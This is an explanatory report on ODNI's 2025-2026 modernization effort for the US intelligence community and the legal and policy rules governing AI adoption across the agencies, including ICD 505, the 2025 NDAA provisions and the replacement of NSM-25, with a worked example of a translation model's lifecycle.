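# The US Intelligence Community's Technology Modernization Effort

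## What ODNI announced and when it began

The technology modernization effort of the US intelligence community (IC) is a collection of policies, shared services and equipment upgrades. Its stated purpose is to make the agencies' computer systems harder to break into, cheaper to run and quicker to take up new tools, including AI. The effort is led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates and sets common policy for the IC. The IC consists of the 18 US government organizations that do intelligence work, including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ODNI itself.

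The main public document is ODNI's short news release, *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (March 26, 2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, used it to present "year-one results" of what ODNI called the largest effort of its kind ever. Most later press coverage is based on that release.

### A start in 2025

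ODNI gave no start date. The phrase "year-one results" and Gabbard's remark that the steps had come "over the past year" put the start in early 2025; Gabbard took office that February. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* also dates the launch to 2025, under the Trump administration, and CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* describes a "year-long effort". Neither the articles nor the release cite an order, directive or budget line that created the effort. There may never have been one, and ODNI may have grouped a year of separate projects under a single name afterwards.

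ODNI wrote in its release that it had carried out the work in support of President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, and placed it under the strategy's third pillar, on modernizing and securing federal networks. But the president issued that strategy in March 2026, as the trade publication MeriTalk noted, so it cannot have been the reason for work that started a year earlier. CyberScoop also noted that the work came first, but found that ODNI's projects match many of the strategy's goals.

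The later date comes from a trade article, *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*. Host (2026) wrote there on August 17, 2026 that ODNI "has launched" its largest-ever modernization effort, but nothing in the article points to a launch that month. A few paragraphs in, Host dates the effort's start to 2025. Host quotes no new statement from ODNI about the effort and relies for much of the article on Defense One, CyberScoop and Politico. The article appeared on ExecutiveGov, a site for companies that sell to the government. It lists five areas in which such companies might find work and repeatedly promotes tickets to a September 24 conference. ExecutiveGov had already covered the March release within days, when Smith (2026) summarized the first year's work in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Details IC Cyber Modernization, Zero Trust Push*.

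### What the Director can order

How much ODNI can modernize depends on how much of the IC it controls, which is less than its name suggests. Of the IC's 18 member organizations, which the law calls elements, only ODNI and the CIA are outside the cabinet departments. The other 16 each belong to a department, and their heads answer to a cabinet secretary as well as to the Director. The FBI's intelligence arm, for example, is in the Justice Department. Nine elements, including the NSA, are in the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

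The Director has the most influence through the budget. Each year the Director puts together the National Intelligence Program, which ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* defines as covering all the IC's programs, projects and activities. The Department of War has a separate budget, the Military Intelligence Program, for intelligence that supports tactical military operations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), one budget process has applied to all 18 elements, but program managers have controlled the resources within it. Moving money between programs is harder still. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted in its report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) that officials may transfer national intelligence funds only as section 102A(d) of the National Security Act allows. A Director who wants an agency to replace an old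 network therefore has the most influence while the next budget is being prepared, and much less over money the agency already has.

The Director also sets common rules through directives for the whole IC, such as Intelligence Community Directive 503, which deals with the security risks of information systems. For shared services, ODNI usually depends on engineers from other IC elements. ODNI's *Chief Information Officer*, a web page about an earlier program, explains that the Director consults the head of an element, then designates that element to build and maintain a service for the whole IC. In 2025, Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, described ODNI as an office that Congress created to coordinate using small staffs. His remark appears in ODNI's *ICYMI*, a roundup of reactions to a reorganization that was to cut the office's workforce sharply.

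ODNI can issue a policy or open a shared database on its own authority, but modernizing the "networks and data centers" mentioned in the March release involves other agencies, which own most of them. ODNI did not name those agencies or explain who did the work.

### Eight claimed results

In plain words, ODNI claimed the following for the first year:

- It dealt with security weaknesses and upgraded networks and data centers.
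- It opened a repository of cybersecurity authorizations for the whole IC. An authorization is an official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a given system or product, and the repository is there so that agencies can stop repeating one another's assessments.
- It wrote and introduced a new zero trust strategy. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for data and trusts no user or device because of its location on a network.
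- It automated more of the IC's threat hunting, the search for intruders whom existing alarms have missed.
- It issued policies and standards to promote reciprocity between the IC and the Department of War, meaning that one agency accepts another's security assessment in place of repeating it.
- It joined the Department of War in using commercial cloud data centers built for classified work, which it said cut costs in half and would ultimately save hundreds of millions of dollars.
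- Gabbard directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI concerned with foreign spying, to act against foreign intelligence services that try to mount cyberattacks on US interests.
- It is developing the policy framework, governance and standards for faster adoption of AI in cybersecurity and other critical technology, which it said would also help systems across the IC work together.

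Of the items it announced, ODNI described only the AI framework as unfinished, and some of the coverage missed this. CyberScoop's story opened by saying the effort had produced policy standards for AI, although it later quoted ODNI's more cautious wording. Smith wrote that ODNI had updated its policy frameworks to speed AI adoption.

ODNI's list omits how many authorizations the repository holds, how many agencies use it, and how much faster intrusions are now detected. It gives quantities only for the shared cloud, without the underlying figures. The press did not independently confirm the claims either. Defense One relied on an anonymous ODNI official, who spoke under ground rules that came with the release and whose account closely follows it. An intelligence service has good reasons to keep details of its networks secret, so none of this makes the claims doubtful, but the public has little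 besides ODNI's word for most of them.

### The August list

Only two of the five headings in the August article, AI policy and the repository of authorizations, correspond to results in the March release. Host also places the order to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center under the repository heading, but in the release it is a separate item unconnected to authorizations.

The other three headings have no counterpart in the release. The first is quantum computing, for which Host draws on the IC's 2026 annual assessment of foreign threats. The second covers five AI research projects at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research funding agency. The third covers In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and a plan to take oversight of it away from the CIA. Defense One's March story also mentioned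 the In-Q-Tel dispute, but as separate news that Politico had broken that week.

Host's article also omits the shared cloud, reciprocity with the Department of War and threat hunting, and it gives zero trust only half a sentence, on where IC money will go next. That is understandable in an article for contractors, who want to know what ODNI may soon be buying. The five topics it covers are all real activities, but Host counts quantum computing, the IARPA projects and In-Q-Tel as part of the modernization effort, which ODNI did not do in March.

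### Is it the largest ever?

ODNI claimed three times in its March release that the effort was the largest ever, but the scope changed each time. In the headline, it was the largest-ever "cybersecurity investment and modernization effort". The opening sentence covered both technology and cybersecurity, and Gabbard was quoted calling it the largest technology investment and modernization effort in the history of the IC. These claims would need different evidence, since a program could easily be the IC's largest cybersecurity effort and still be small beside its move to cloud computing.

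Testing any version of the claim would require the cost of the effort, the period it covers and the cost of the next-largest effort. ODNI published none of these. Although the release is about investment, the only sums of money in it are savings.

The IC Information Technology Enterprise, the earlier program on ODNI's web page, was not clearly a smaller undertaking than the one Gabbard announced. It aimed to move agencies from their own separate systems to a common platform, with services that included a shared desktop, a joint cloud, and common ways of identifying users and authorizing their access. Defense One describes the IC's modernization as a push that has spanned several administrations and sped up over the past decade with the shift to the cloud. If so, the size of any one "effort" depends a good deal on what its sponsors count as part of it.

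The published intelligence budget gives a sense of scale but cannot settle the matter. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from ODNI's budget table, those for 2026 from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and those for 2027 from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

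| Fiscal year | National program, requested | National program, appropriated | Military program, requested | Military program, appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | not in ODNI's table | 33.6 | not in ODNI's table |
| 2027 | 81.9 | – | 50.0 | – |

The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, which is a small cut after inflation. *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) announced the first request on June 4, 2025, and ODNI announced the second separately on April 21, 2026. All the growth in the 2027 intelligence request is on the military side.

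The effort's first year ran across fiscal 2025 and 2026. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion to the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2025, including supplemental funding, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). That was $3.2 billion less than the year before. The request rose by $8.5 billion, or about 12 percent, for fiscal 2026. By law the Director must disclose the appropriated amount within 30 days after a fiscal year ends, but ODNI's table has no such figure for 2026. It does not yet include the 2027 request either.

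These totals don't show whether there was a technology drive. Spending on computers could have grown in 2025 even as the overall budget shrank, and the larger request for 2026 could have been for satellites. As the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* explains, the government releases only the two program totals each year, although Congress has occasionally debated publishing a figure for each of the 18 elements. A published breakdown by type of spending is even less likely. Even if ODNI saved all of the claimed "hundreds of millions" of dollars in one year, the savings would be at most little more than one percent of the national request.

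Some members of Congress are better placed to check the "largest-ever" claim. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attaches a classified spending schedule to its yearly bill. The appropriations committees of both houses may see the schedule, as may any senator under Senate rules. No member appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed the claim. It came without a figure, so although it may be true, the public cannot currently verify it.

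### What the effort inherited

Much of the March list was already in writing before Gabbard arrived. In May 2024, under Director Avril Haines, ODNI published its *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024), a technology roadmap. More than 100 technical leaders drew up its recommendations and all 18 IC elements endorsed it, according to ODNI (2024) in the accompanying announcement. The roadmap has target dates for most of its aims, some as late as fiscal 2030, but ODNI stated in the introduction that the vision "does not mandate IC element action".

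The table sets the March 2026 results beside the nearest aims in the 2024 roadmap.

| March 2026 release | May 2024 roadmap |
|---|---|
| Modernized networks and data centers | Wider coverage and more capacity for the IC network by fiscal 2028; maximum resilience by fiscal 2029 |
| Repository of authorizations; reciprocity | Elements to trust one another's evidence for authorizations; revised process by fiscal 2027; automated recommendations by fiscal 2030 |
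| New zero trust strategy | Existing strategy for 2023–2028; "basic" maturity by September 30, 2025, "intermediate" by September 30, 2027 |
| More automated threat hunting | Standards for real-time threat detection by fiscal 2027; detection and alerts across the IC by fiscal 2028 |
| Classified commercial cloud shared with the Department of War | Several competing cloud providers under one IC contract; a plan for using them together by fiscal 2027 |
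| Counterintelligence center directed against foreign cyberattackers | No matching cybersecurity initiative |
| AI policy framework in development | An initiative to advance AI "at scale" |
| No mention | Quantum-resistant encryption for networks by fiscal 2027 and for other services by fiscal 2029 |

The overlap is closest on zero trust. In March 2026, ODNI presented its strategy as new and as a shift to a data-centric model that protects information wherever it is. Two years earlier, the ODNI roadmap had already cited a zero trust strategy and called for a data-centric approach that would protect data at the source, however and wherever someone accessed it. The 2026 strategy may well be a new document with stricter or better requirements, but the idea was not new. The deadline for agencies to reach "basic" maturity fell within the first year of Gabbard's effort, and ODNI did not say in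 March whether they had met it.

AI policy has a similar history. In 2024, Federal News Network's *Intelligence community pushes for 'AI at scale' under new IT roadmap* reported, based on an interview with Adele Merritt, then the IC's chief information officer, that IC technology leaders were already developing guidance on AI standards and services. Almost two years later, ODNI was either still developing standards or doing so again.

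Other items go further than the roadmap did. A working repository would give elements a place to find one another's evidence, which goes beyond agreeing that they ought to trust it. The roadmap's cloud initiative covered choosing among competing vendors and moving data between them, but it contained no plan to share data centers with the Pentagon. Threat hunting differs from the roadmap's detection and alerting because hunters look for what the alerts missed. Gabbard's ODNI can fairly claim to have added something in these areas, if the results are as it described them.

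Encryption that can withstand quantum computers had its own initiative and two deadlines in 2024, but the March release does not mention it. Quantum computing therefore already had a place in the IC's technology plans when Host put it on the August list, although ODNI left it out of its account of what it had done in the first year.

### Since August 2026

ODNI does not appear to have published anything more about the effort between the August article and early December 2026. MeriTalk's *ODNI Chief Tulsi Gabbard to Depart Next Month* reported in May that Gabbard was leaving. Jay Clayton was Director by October 5, when *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he was taking on the White House's AI portfolio.

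The most relevant news since then is a breach of an unclassified system of the CIA and ODNI, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported on November 24, 2026 in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*. One person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach, and a second said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. The breach alone does not show whether the modernization effort has worked. Intelligence agencies are constant targets, and ODNI has never said which networks it modernized, so outsiders cannot tell whether this system was among them.

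## Rules for adopting AI across the intelligence agencies

The law already required the work on AI policy, governance and standards that ODNI said it was doing in March 2026. Congress made the Director responsible for IC-wide AI policies in December 2022, and a year later it set a deadline of December 22, 2024. ODNI issued a directive on AI for the whole IC in January 2025, shortly before Gabbard took office. Defense One mentioned neither the law nor the directive in its story on the new framework. The directive assigned responsibilities but left many of the detailed rules for later, and ODNI does not appear to have published any of them since.

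### What the law requires

The main law is section 3334m of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted it as part of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2023 and has amended it twice. The U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* gives the current wording and the history of the changes.

The Director must set policies, standards and procedures for how the IC buys, builds, uses and maintains AI. Congress's stated purpose is "to accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI. The Director must also advise agency heads on budgeting for AI and for the data and computing it needs. Each agency head must name a senior official to lead on AI.

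The amendment of December 2023 added the deadline and a list of what the policies must do:

- Establish a common vocabulary for AI and machine learning.
- Specify when agencies must monitor a model continuously, and under what conditions they should retrain or retire it.
- Explain how agencies should set performance goals and enforce them in contracts with vendors.
- Specify how to audit models and what documents the auditors should receive.
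- Specify when agencies must test a model against attacks on its availability, integrity or privacy. Such attacks might crash it, corrupt its results or extract private data from it.
- Set guidelines for tracking other systems that would be affected if an agency retrained or retired a model.
- Set minimum documentation for vendors' products, in line where necessary with what the IC asks of its own developers.
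- Set minimum standards for documenting synthetic training data, which a computer generates, and data that developers have altered or filled in.
- Give guidance on buying a model that someone else trained and then modifying it.

The Director must review or revise each policy every year. Section 3334m has no penalty for a late or incomplete policy, so enforcement depends on the congressional committees that oversee the IC.

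### The directive of January 2025

ODNI had been promising a directive for months. In May 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the office was writing its first one on AI, with minimum standards for all 18 elements. John Beieler, then ODNI's science and technology chief, said it would start at a "very high level" because ODNI did not want to be "dictatorial" while it was still working out much of the subject itself. He would not forecast a release date, although the legal deadline was about seven months away. That August, he told The Washington Times (2024) that the rules should hold up regardless of who was in charge.

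ODNI has only four kinds of policy instrument: directives, guidance, standards and memorandums. The directive has to come first, an ODNI official told the trade publication DefenseScoop, and "then everything hangs off of that."

Director Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 on January 17, 2025. That was 26 days after the deadline and three days before the change of administration. ODNI later made what it called technical amendments to reflect orders that President Trump signed on his first day in office. The version Haines signed, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, gave the IC's diversity chief a role in checking compliance with non-discrimination and accessibility law. The amended version, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops that role but keeps the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias.

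The directive puts a chief AI officer for the whole IC in charge of AI strategy and of carrying out the directive. Each element must also have its own chief AI officer, who sits on a council under the IC-wide officer. The heads of elements had 30 days, until February 16, 2025, to report their choices. The directive is less complete below this level when compared with the list in the law.

| The law calls for | The directive provides |
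|---|---|
| A common vocabulary | A definition of AI, but no wider list of terms |
| Continuous monitoring, and conditions for retraining or retiring models | Testing for unexpected changes in performance, at intervals each agency chooses; no conditions for retraining or retirement |
| Performance goals that contracts enforce | No rule on contracts |
| Instructions for audits | Periodic audits by each agency; nothing on what documents auditors get |
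| Rules on when to test against attacks | Approval from the agency's chief AI officer before anyone simulates an attack; nothing on when to do so |
| Tracking of dependent systems | At least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously affect other agencies |
| Minimum documentation from vendors | A central registry of models, whose contents the IC's chief AI officer decides |
| Standards for documenting synthetic data | An instruction to the IC's chief data officer to write them |
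| Guidance on modifying other developers' models | A rule that agencies use only synthetic or lawfully obtained data; more guidance to follow |

The directive alone does not do everything Congress asked for. It also required the IC's chief AI officer to write a risk management framework, guidance on data about Americans, and guidelines for judging whether a model could leak classified material, but it set no deadlines. ODNI may have completed some of these tasks in documents it has not released, since many IC rules are internal or classified.

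"Is developing" therefore most likely means that in March 2026 ODNI was working on the lower-level guidance and standards that the directive called for, though it may instead have been rewriting the directive. ODNI's web page *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed ICD 505 in April 2026, but it carried a notice that all IC policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". ODNI has written narrow standards before. Federal News Network reported on one, signed on December 2, 2024, that tells analysts how to cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

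### What Congress added in December 2025

Congress expanded the duties on December 18, 2025, three months before ODNI announced its framework. The additions are in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Public Law 119-60), which includes that year's Intelligence Authorization Act. The Government Publishing Office's April 2026 copy of the U.S. Code still has the older text of section 3334m, so the act is the better starting point for checking these duties.

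Section 6603 deals mostly with testing. The IC's chief AI officer, or another officer the Director picks, must set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks and methods for common uses, including machine translation, object detection and object recognition. The standards must also cover fairness, transparency and lawfulness as well as performance. The chief AI officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment, at one or more levels of classification, where agencies can test models before buying them.

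The same section extends the IC's AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. An agency therefore cannot treat a commercial model as an ordinary consumer product after copying it onto a secret network.

Section 6602 promotes sharing AI systems between elements. It also changed the title of each element's AI lead to chief AI officer, which the directive had already done. The IC's chief information officer has one year to identify the AI systems with the most potential for reuse by other elements with little modification. For those systems, each chief AI officer must adopt a policy that promotes sharing custom code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The sharing must be practical and must protect intelligence sources and methods.

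The chief information officer must also supply model contract terms. These should settle who has rights to data, reduce dependence on proprietary information and encourage competition, partly by favoring products that work with those of other vendors. Agency heads must consider the terms but don't have to use them. They must also track how well their AI performs, whether they bought it or built it.

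Section 6603 includes a narrow rule on political slant in AI models. Its new duties on testing and public models do not authorize anyone in the IC to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint", so an official cannot use the testing standards as a pretext for such a demand. But the rule only governs how two subsections are interpreted. It carries no penalty and does not address demands that rest on some other authority.

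The other is section 6604, headed "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems". DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose models anyone can download. The section requires the Director to write standards and guidelines that make agencies and their contractors remove the DeepSeek application from national security systems, with exceptions for national security purposes and research. It does not impose a ban itself. Its definition of the DeepSeek "application or any successor application or service" clearly covers the company's chatbot. It is less clear whether the definition covers a DeepSeek model that an agency downloads and runs on its own computers, and the Director's guidelines would need to settle this.

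A related provision, section 6621, requires ODNI, the CIA, the NSA and three other agencies to each measure their adoption of emerging technology with a single set of metrics and brief Congress on the results.

### Which of the older guidance still applies

Three older documents supplement the directive. The 2020 ethics principles have the firmest standing. Intelligence Community News' *IC releases AI framework* reported their release on July 23, 2020, under John Ratcliffe, the Director in Trump's first term. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commits the agencies, among other things, to respect the law, act with integrity, apply human judgment, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights, and limit how far adversaries can influence their AI. An accompanying ethics framework helps staff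 apply the principles. The principles are general norms and do not override laws or other policies. But section 3334m requires the Director's AI policies to be consistent with them or with successor guidance, so ODNI could replace them but not ignore them.

The second document is the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, dated October 24, 2024. It restricts certain uses of AI and sets minimum practices for managing risk. It accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's memorandum on AI, published as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ICD 505 requires the IC's own risk framework to include the Biden framework's restrictions and practices, and requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI in line with both Biden documents.

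The third is interim guidance on foundation models, which are AI systems trained on broad data and suited to many uses. Government lawyers wrote it to explain how older surveillance rules apply to these models. The main rules are Executive Order 12333, the basic presidential order on intelligence activities, and the guidelines that the Attorney General approves for each agency under it. They protect information about "U.S. persons", who include citizens and permanent residents. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) explained that new guidance was necessary because the existing rules assume databases of retrievable records, while a model encodes its training data as patterns. Feldman dated the guidance to November 2024 and called it an important first step.

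The central rule in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024) is that buying a model generally does not count as collecting the data it was trained on. It may count if the agency can access the original data and has the authority and intent to do so. Lawyers were to review the guidance every six months after Biden's memorandum, which would have meant four reviews by October 2026. The results of any reviews that took place are not public.

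President Trump complicated these rules on June 5, 2026, with a new memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the last line of its policy section, but does not list that guidance.

The October 2024 framework is the most likely to have lapsed, because it accompanied the memorandum that Trump rescinded. The status of the interim guidance is less certain. It cites the framework but mainly interprets Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General's guidelines, which Trump left in place, and agencies would have to answer the same legal questions without it. ICD 505 probably remains in force. Haines issued it under the National Security Act and section 3334m, and Trump's memorandum directs agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance is out, which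 would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed. But the directive now refers in several places to rules that the president has withdrawn.

The IC's public website does not show whether the national security framework is still in force. In July 2026, the site listed the ethics principles, the ethics framework, the national security framework and the interim guidance on one page. A copy of the page from November 21 still listed all four, but with new names. The 2020 ethics principles were now called "Principles of Super Intelligence Ethics", and the national security framework was called a "Framework to Advance SI Governance". Someone had therefore edited the page after Trump's memorandum and left the framework on it. ODNI may regard the framework as still in force, or the editor may only have replaced one term with another.

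The administration has officially called all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, since September 2026. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The State Department ordered its staff to use it in emails, speeches and official titles but to preserve legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. The IC went further by listing documents from 2020 and 2024 under new titles on its page. The change has no visible effect on anyone's duties, and Section 3334m still refers to artificial intelligence. Readers looking for the older documents need the original titles.

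### Which deadlines ODNI has met

Trump withdrew Biden's rules and ordered new ones to be written within 90 or 120 days. The most important is a policy on governing AI in national security systems, the computer systems that the government uses for intelligence, military and similar work. The Office of Management and Budget is to write it with the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for such systems. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* lays out the committee's structure. The table combines these deadlines with those in the law and in ICD 505.

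| Duty | Due | Publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IC-wide AI policies | December 22, 2024 | ICD 505, 26 days late and incomplete |
| Names of agencies' chief AI officers to ODNI | February 16, 2025 | No list |
| First yearly review of ICD 505 | January 17, 2026, if counted from its signing | Technical amendments and a general review of IC policies |
| Guidelines on removing DeepSeek | February 16, 2026 | Nothing |
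| Policy on AI in national security systems; classified annex to Trump's memorandum | September 3, 2026 | Nothing |
| Technology adoption metrics at six agencies | September 14, 2026 | Nothing |
| Revised purchasing procedures, standard testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risk | October 3, 2026 | Nothing |
| List of reusable AI systems; briefings to Congress on the metrics | December 18, 2026 | Not yet due |

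The directive is the only confirmed product. "Nothing" in the table means only that no document is public. The annex is classified by design, agencies may have sent the metrics to Congress privately, and White House officials have to review the testing methods and the risk strategy before they are published. The lack of public guidelines for removing DeepSeek is harder to excuse, because contractors have to follow them too and a rule for removing a well-known app would reveal little about intelligence work.

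Several duties in the December 2025 law have no deadline. They include the testing standards, secure test environments, sharing policies and model contract terms, which are the parts most likely to affect how quickly agencies can adopt AI.

### One model from purchase to retirement

Suppose an intelligence agency plans to run a commercial AI model on its own classified network to translate intercepted messages from Persian.

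Because the agency is buying a model and hosting it itself, it has "acquired" the model under the interim guidance, and nearly all the rules apply. If an analyst had instead used a free translation website on the same terms as everyone else, most of ICD 505 would not apply, but the IC's risk framework and the interim guidance on what people may type into a public model still would.

The agency first tests the model. ICD 505 does not cover a trial run only to decide on a purchase, but the trial should follow the standards Congress ordered in 2025. Staff would load the model into a secure test environment and score it on the IC's benchmark for machine translation. Testing "in proportion to risk" ought to mean harder tests for intercepted messages than for newspaper articles, since a mistranslated message could lead the agency to watch the wrong person. Until the IC's chief AI officer sets the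 standards, the agency has to choose its own tests.

An agency buying a model must look into how the vendor trained it, as far as practicable. The interim guidance allows the purchase only if it is lawful and the model's value outweighs the risks that the agency cannot reduce. The agency's lawyers would normally conclude that buying the model does not amount to collecting the personal data in its training set. If the vendor also offered a copy of that data, the lawyers would have to reconsider.

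The contract should set performance goals, such as a maximum error rate on names and numbers, and give the agency a remedy if the model misses them. The vendor should document the model and any synthetic sentences used to train it. The IC's model contract terms, once they exist, would help the agency avoid a translation system that works only with one company's other products.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum also requires that the vendor have no way to switch off, degrade or materially change the model without the government's knowledge and approval. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, predicted that the memorandum's principles would become contract requirements. An agency may insist that the model translate a political slogan accurately, but it could not cite the IC's testing standards to make the vendor favor one side's vocabulary.

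Before an agency signs a software agreement, a separate law, section 3334n in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, requires its head to certify to the Director that the software is the latest version, or explain why it isn't. The certification must also state that the software can work with new technologies such as AI and that the agency reviewed it thoroughly and found no superior alternative. The Director can exempt an agency where the requirement would create security or operational risks.

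Before analysts use the model to translate intercepts, the agency must approve it for that purpose, assess its impact and enter it in the IC's model registry, if the registry exists. The agency must also decide whether this is a restricted use, which is awkward because ICD 505 takes its list of restrictions from the framework that Trump appears to have withdrawn. The agency may waive a minimum risk practice, but it must report the waiver to the IC's chief AI officer within three days.

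The vendor's model may do badly on slang, so the agency decides to fine-tune it by training it further on old intercepts and its linguists' translations. Fine-tuning changes the agency's legal obligations more than any other step. The agency must now follow its Attorney General guidelines on using the intercepts. If some came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs much electronic surveillance inside the United States, the agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before using them.

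When an agency fine-tunes a model on classified data, its chief AI officer must also judge whether the model could reveal or recreate that data. If it reasonably could, all its output takes the data's highest classification, unless existing classification guidance supports a different marking. A model trained on Top Secret intercepts would by default produce Top Secret translations, even of a public news article. The agency might do better to keep two copies of the model and fine-tune only one.

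Using AI to translate a message that an agency already holds does not count as new collection. But if the model adds a detail about an American from its training data, and the analyst saves or uses that detail, the agency must presume that it has collected it, and the rules on U.S. persons apply. The translation should carry a watermark or other notice that AI produced it, unless security prevents this. The analyst remains responsible for conclusions drawn from the translation and must be able to reject it.

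The agency then keeps testing the model, because its accuracy may fall as slang changes. It must tell users how to report errors and misuse, and audit the model periodically. Staff need permission from the agency's chief AI officer before they try to trick the model with malicious input.

When an agency fine-tunes a model on intelligence, another agency may ask for a copy. The 2025 law favors sharing, at least for systems on the IC's list of reusable ones, and names model weights. But the interim guidance does not authorize an agency to share a model fine-tuned on intelligence, and calls for separate legal consideration of any plan to do so. The vendor's original model would be easier to share, if the license allows it, but it lacks the fine-tuning that made the model useful. The sharing provision will not achieve much unless ODNI resolves this conflict.

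The fewest rules apply to retiring a model. The law calls for conditions under which agencies should retire one, but the directive has none, so the agency would have to rely on the performance goals in its contract. If another agency depends on the translations, the owner must notify the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days before an expected shutdown that could significantly harm that agency's work. The owner's chief AI officer oversees the model's disposal. A fine-tuned copy that could reveal intercepts must stay on systems approved for that data until the owner deletes it.

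### Do common rules speed adoption or slow it?

Supporters of common rules can first point out that, without them, the agencies were setting their own limits on AI in 2024, as The Washington Times reported. In the same article, Jason Barrett, ODNI's open-source intelligence executive, described a similar problem with commercial data, saying he did not want "18 different approaches" and 18 sets of contracts. In the translation example, a second agency could save months if it could reuse the first one's test results, vendor documents and contract.

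Clear legal rules can also make cautious officials more willing to act. The interim guidance restricts agencies in many ways, but it gives their lawyers a usable answer on whether buying a model means collecting its training data. Without that answer, a single general counsel with doubts could hold up a purchase. Shared contract terms might also strengthen the government's bargaining position. One contributor to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a collection of expert views from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that what governments and companies require and buy over the next three years will determine which firms operate at scale, and on whose terms.

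Trump made the opposing case in his June 2026 memorandum, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), cited surging demand for AI in national security work. The translation example partly supports his complaint, because the agency has to deal with its AI chief, lawyers, privacy officials and ODNI, and perhaps the Justice Department, before it can improve the model on its own data. ICD 505 also lets each agency repeat the evaluation for its own purposes, so a common rule does not guarantee that the second purchase is faster.

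Observers disagreed about how the memorandum would affect such rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) saw it as a shift from governance first to speed first. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) put more emphasis on how it combined speed with protection against foreign theft and manipulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. But Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach.

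The text supports parts of each reading. Trump wants agencies to have the most advanced models "without delay". He also ordered a governance policy, standard testing methods, baseline security practices and joint exchanges for data and models, which are all common rules or shared services. He seems to object more to Biden's particular rules than to having rules for the whole national security establishment.

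No public figures show how long an agency takes to put a new model into use, or whether ICD 505 changed that. The metrics Congress ordered might help, but each agency may use its own process and will report to Congress in briefings, so comparisons could be difficult even for the committees. Common rules probably slow the first agency to adopt a model and help those that follow, if the later agencies accept the earlier work. If so, common rules make the most sense for widely shared tasks such as translation, and the least sense for a tool that only one agency will use.

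Changing the rules can also delay adoption by leaving gaps in them. Biden's memorandum lasted just over 19 months, and six months after Trump replaced it, the policy meant to take over its role is still not public. An agency buying a translation model in December 2026 can find out most of its duties, but not which uses are restricted or which tests the IC will eventually require. A careful official might reasonably wait until those rules are available.

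## Where the agencies' AI comes from

The CIA and the NSA both announced or planned large reorganizations in 2026 to adopt AI faster, while ODNI was still working on its common standards.

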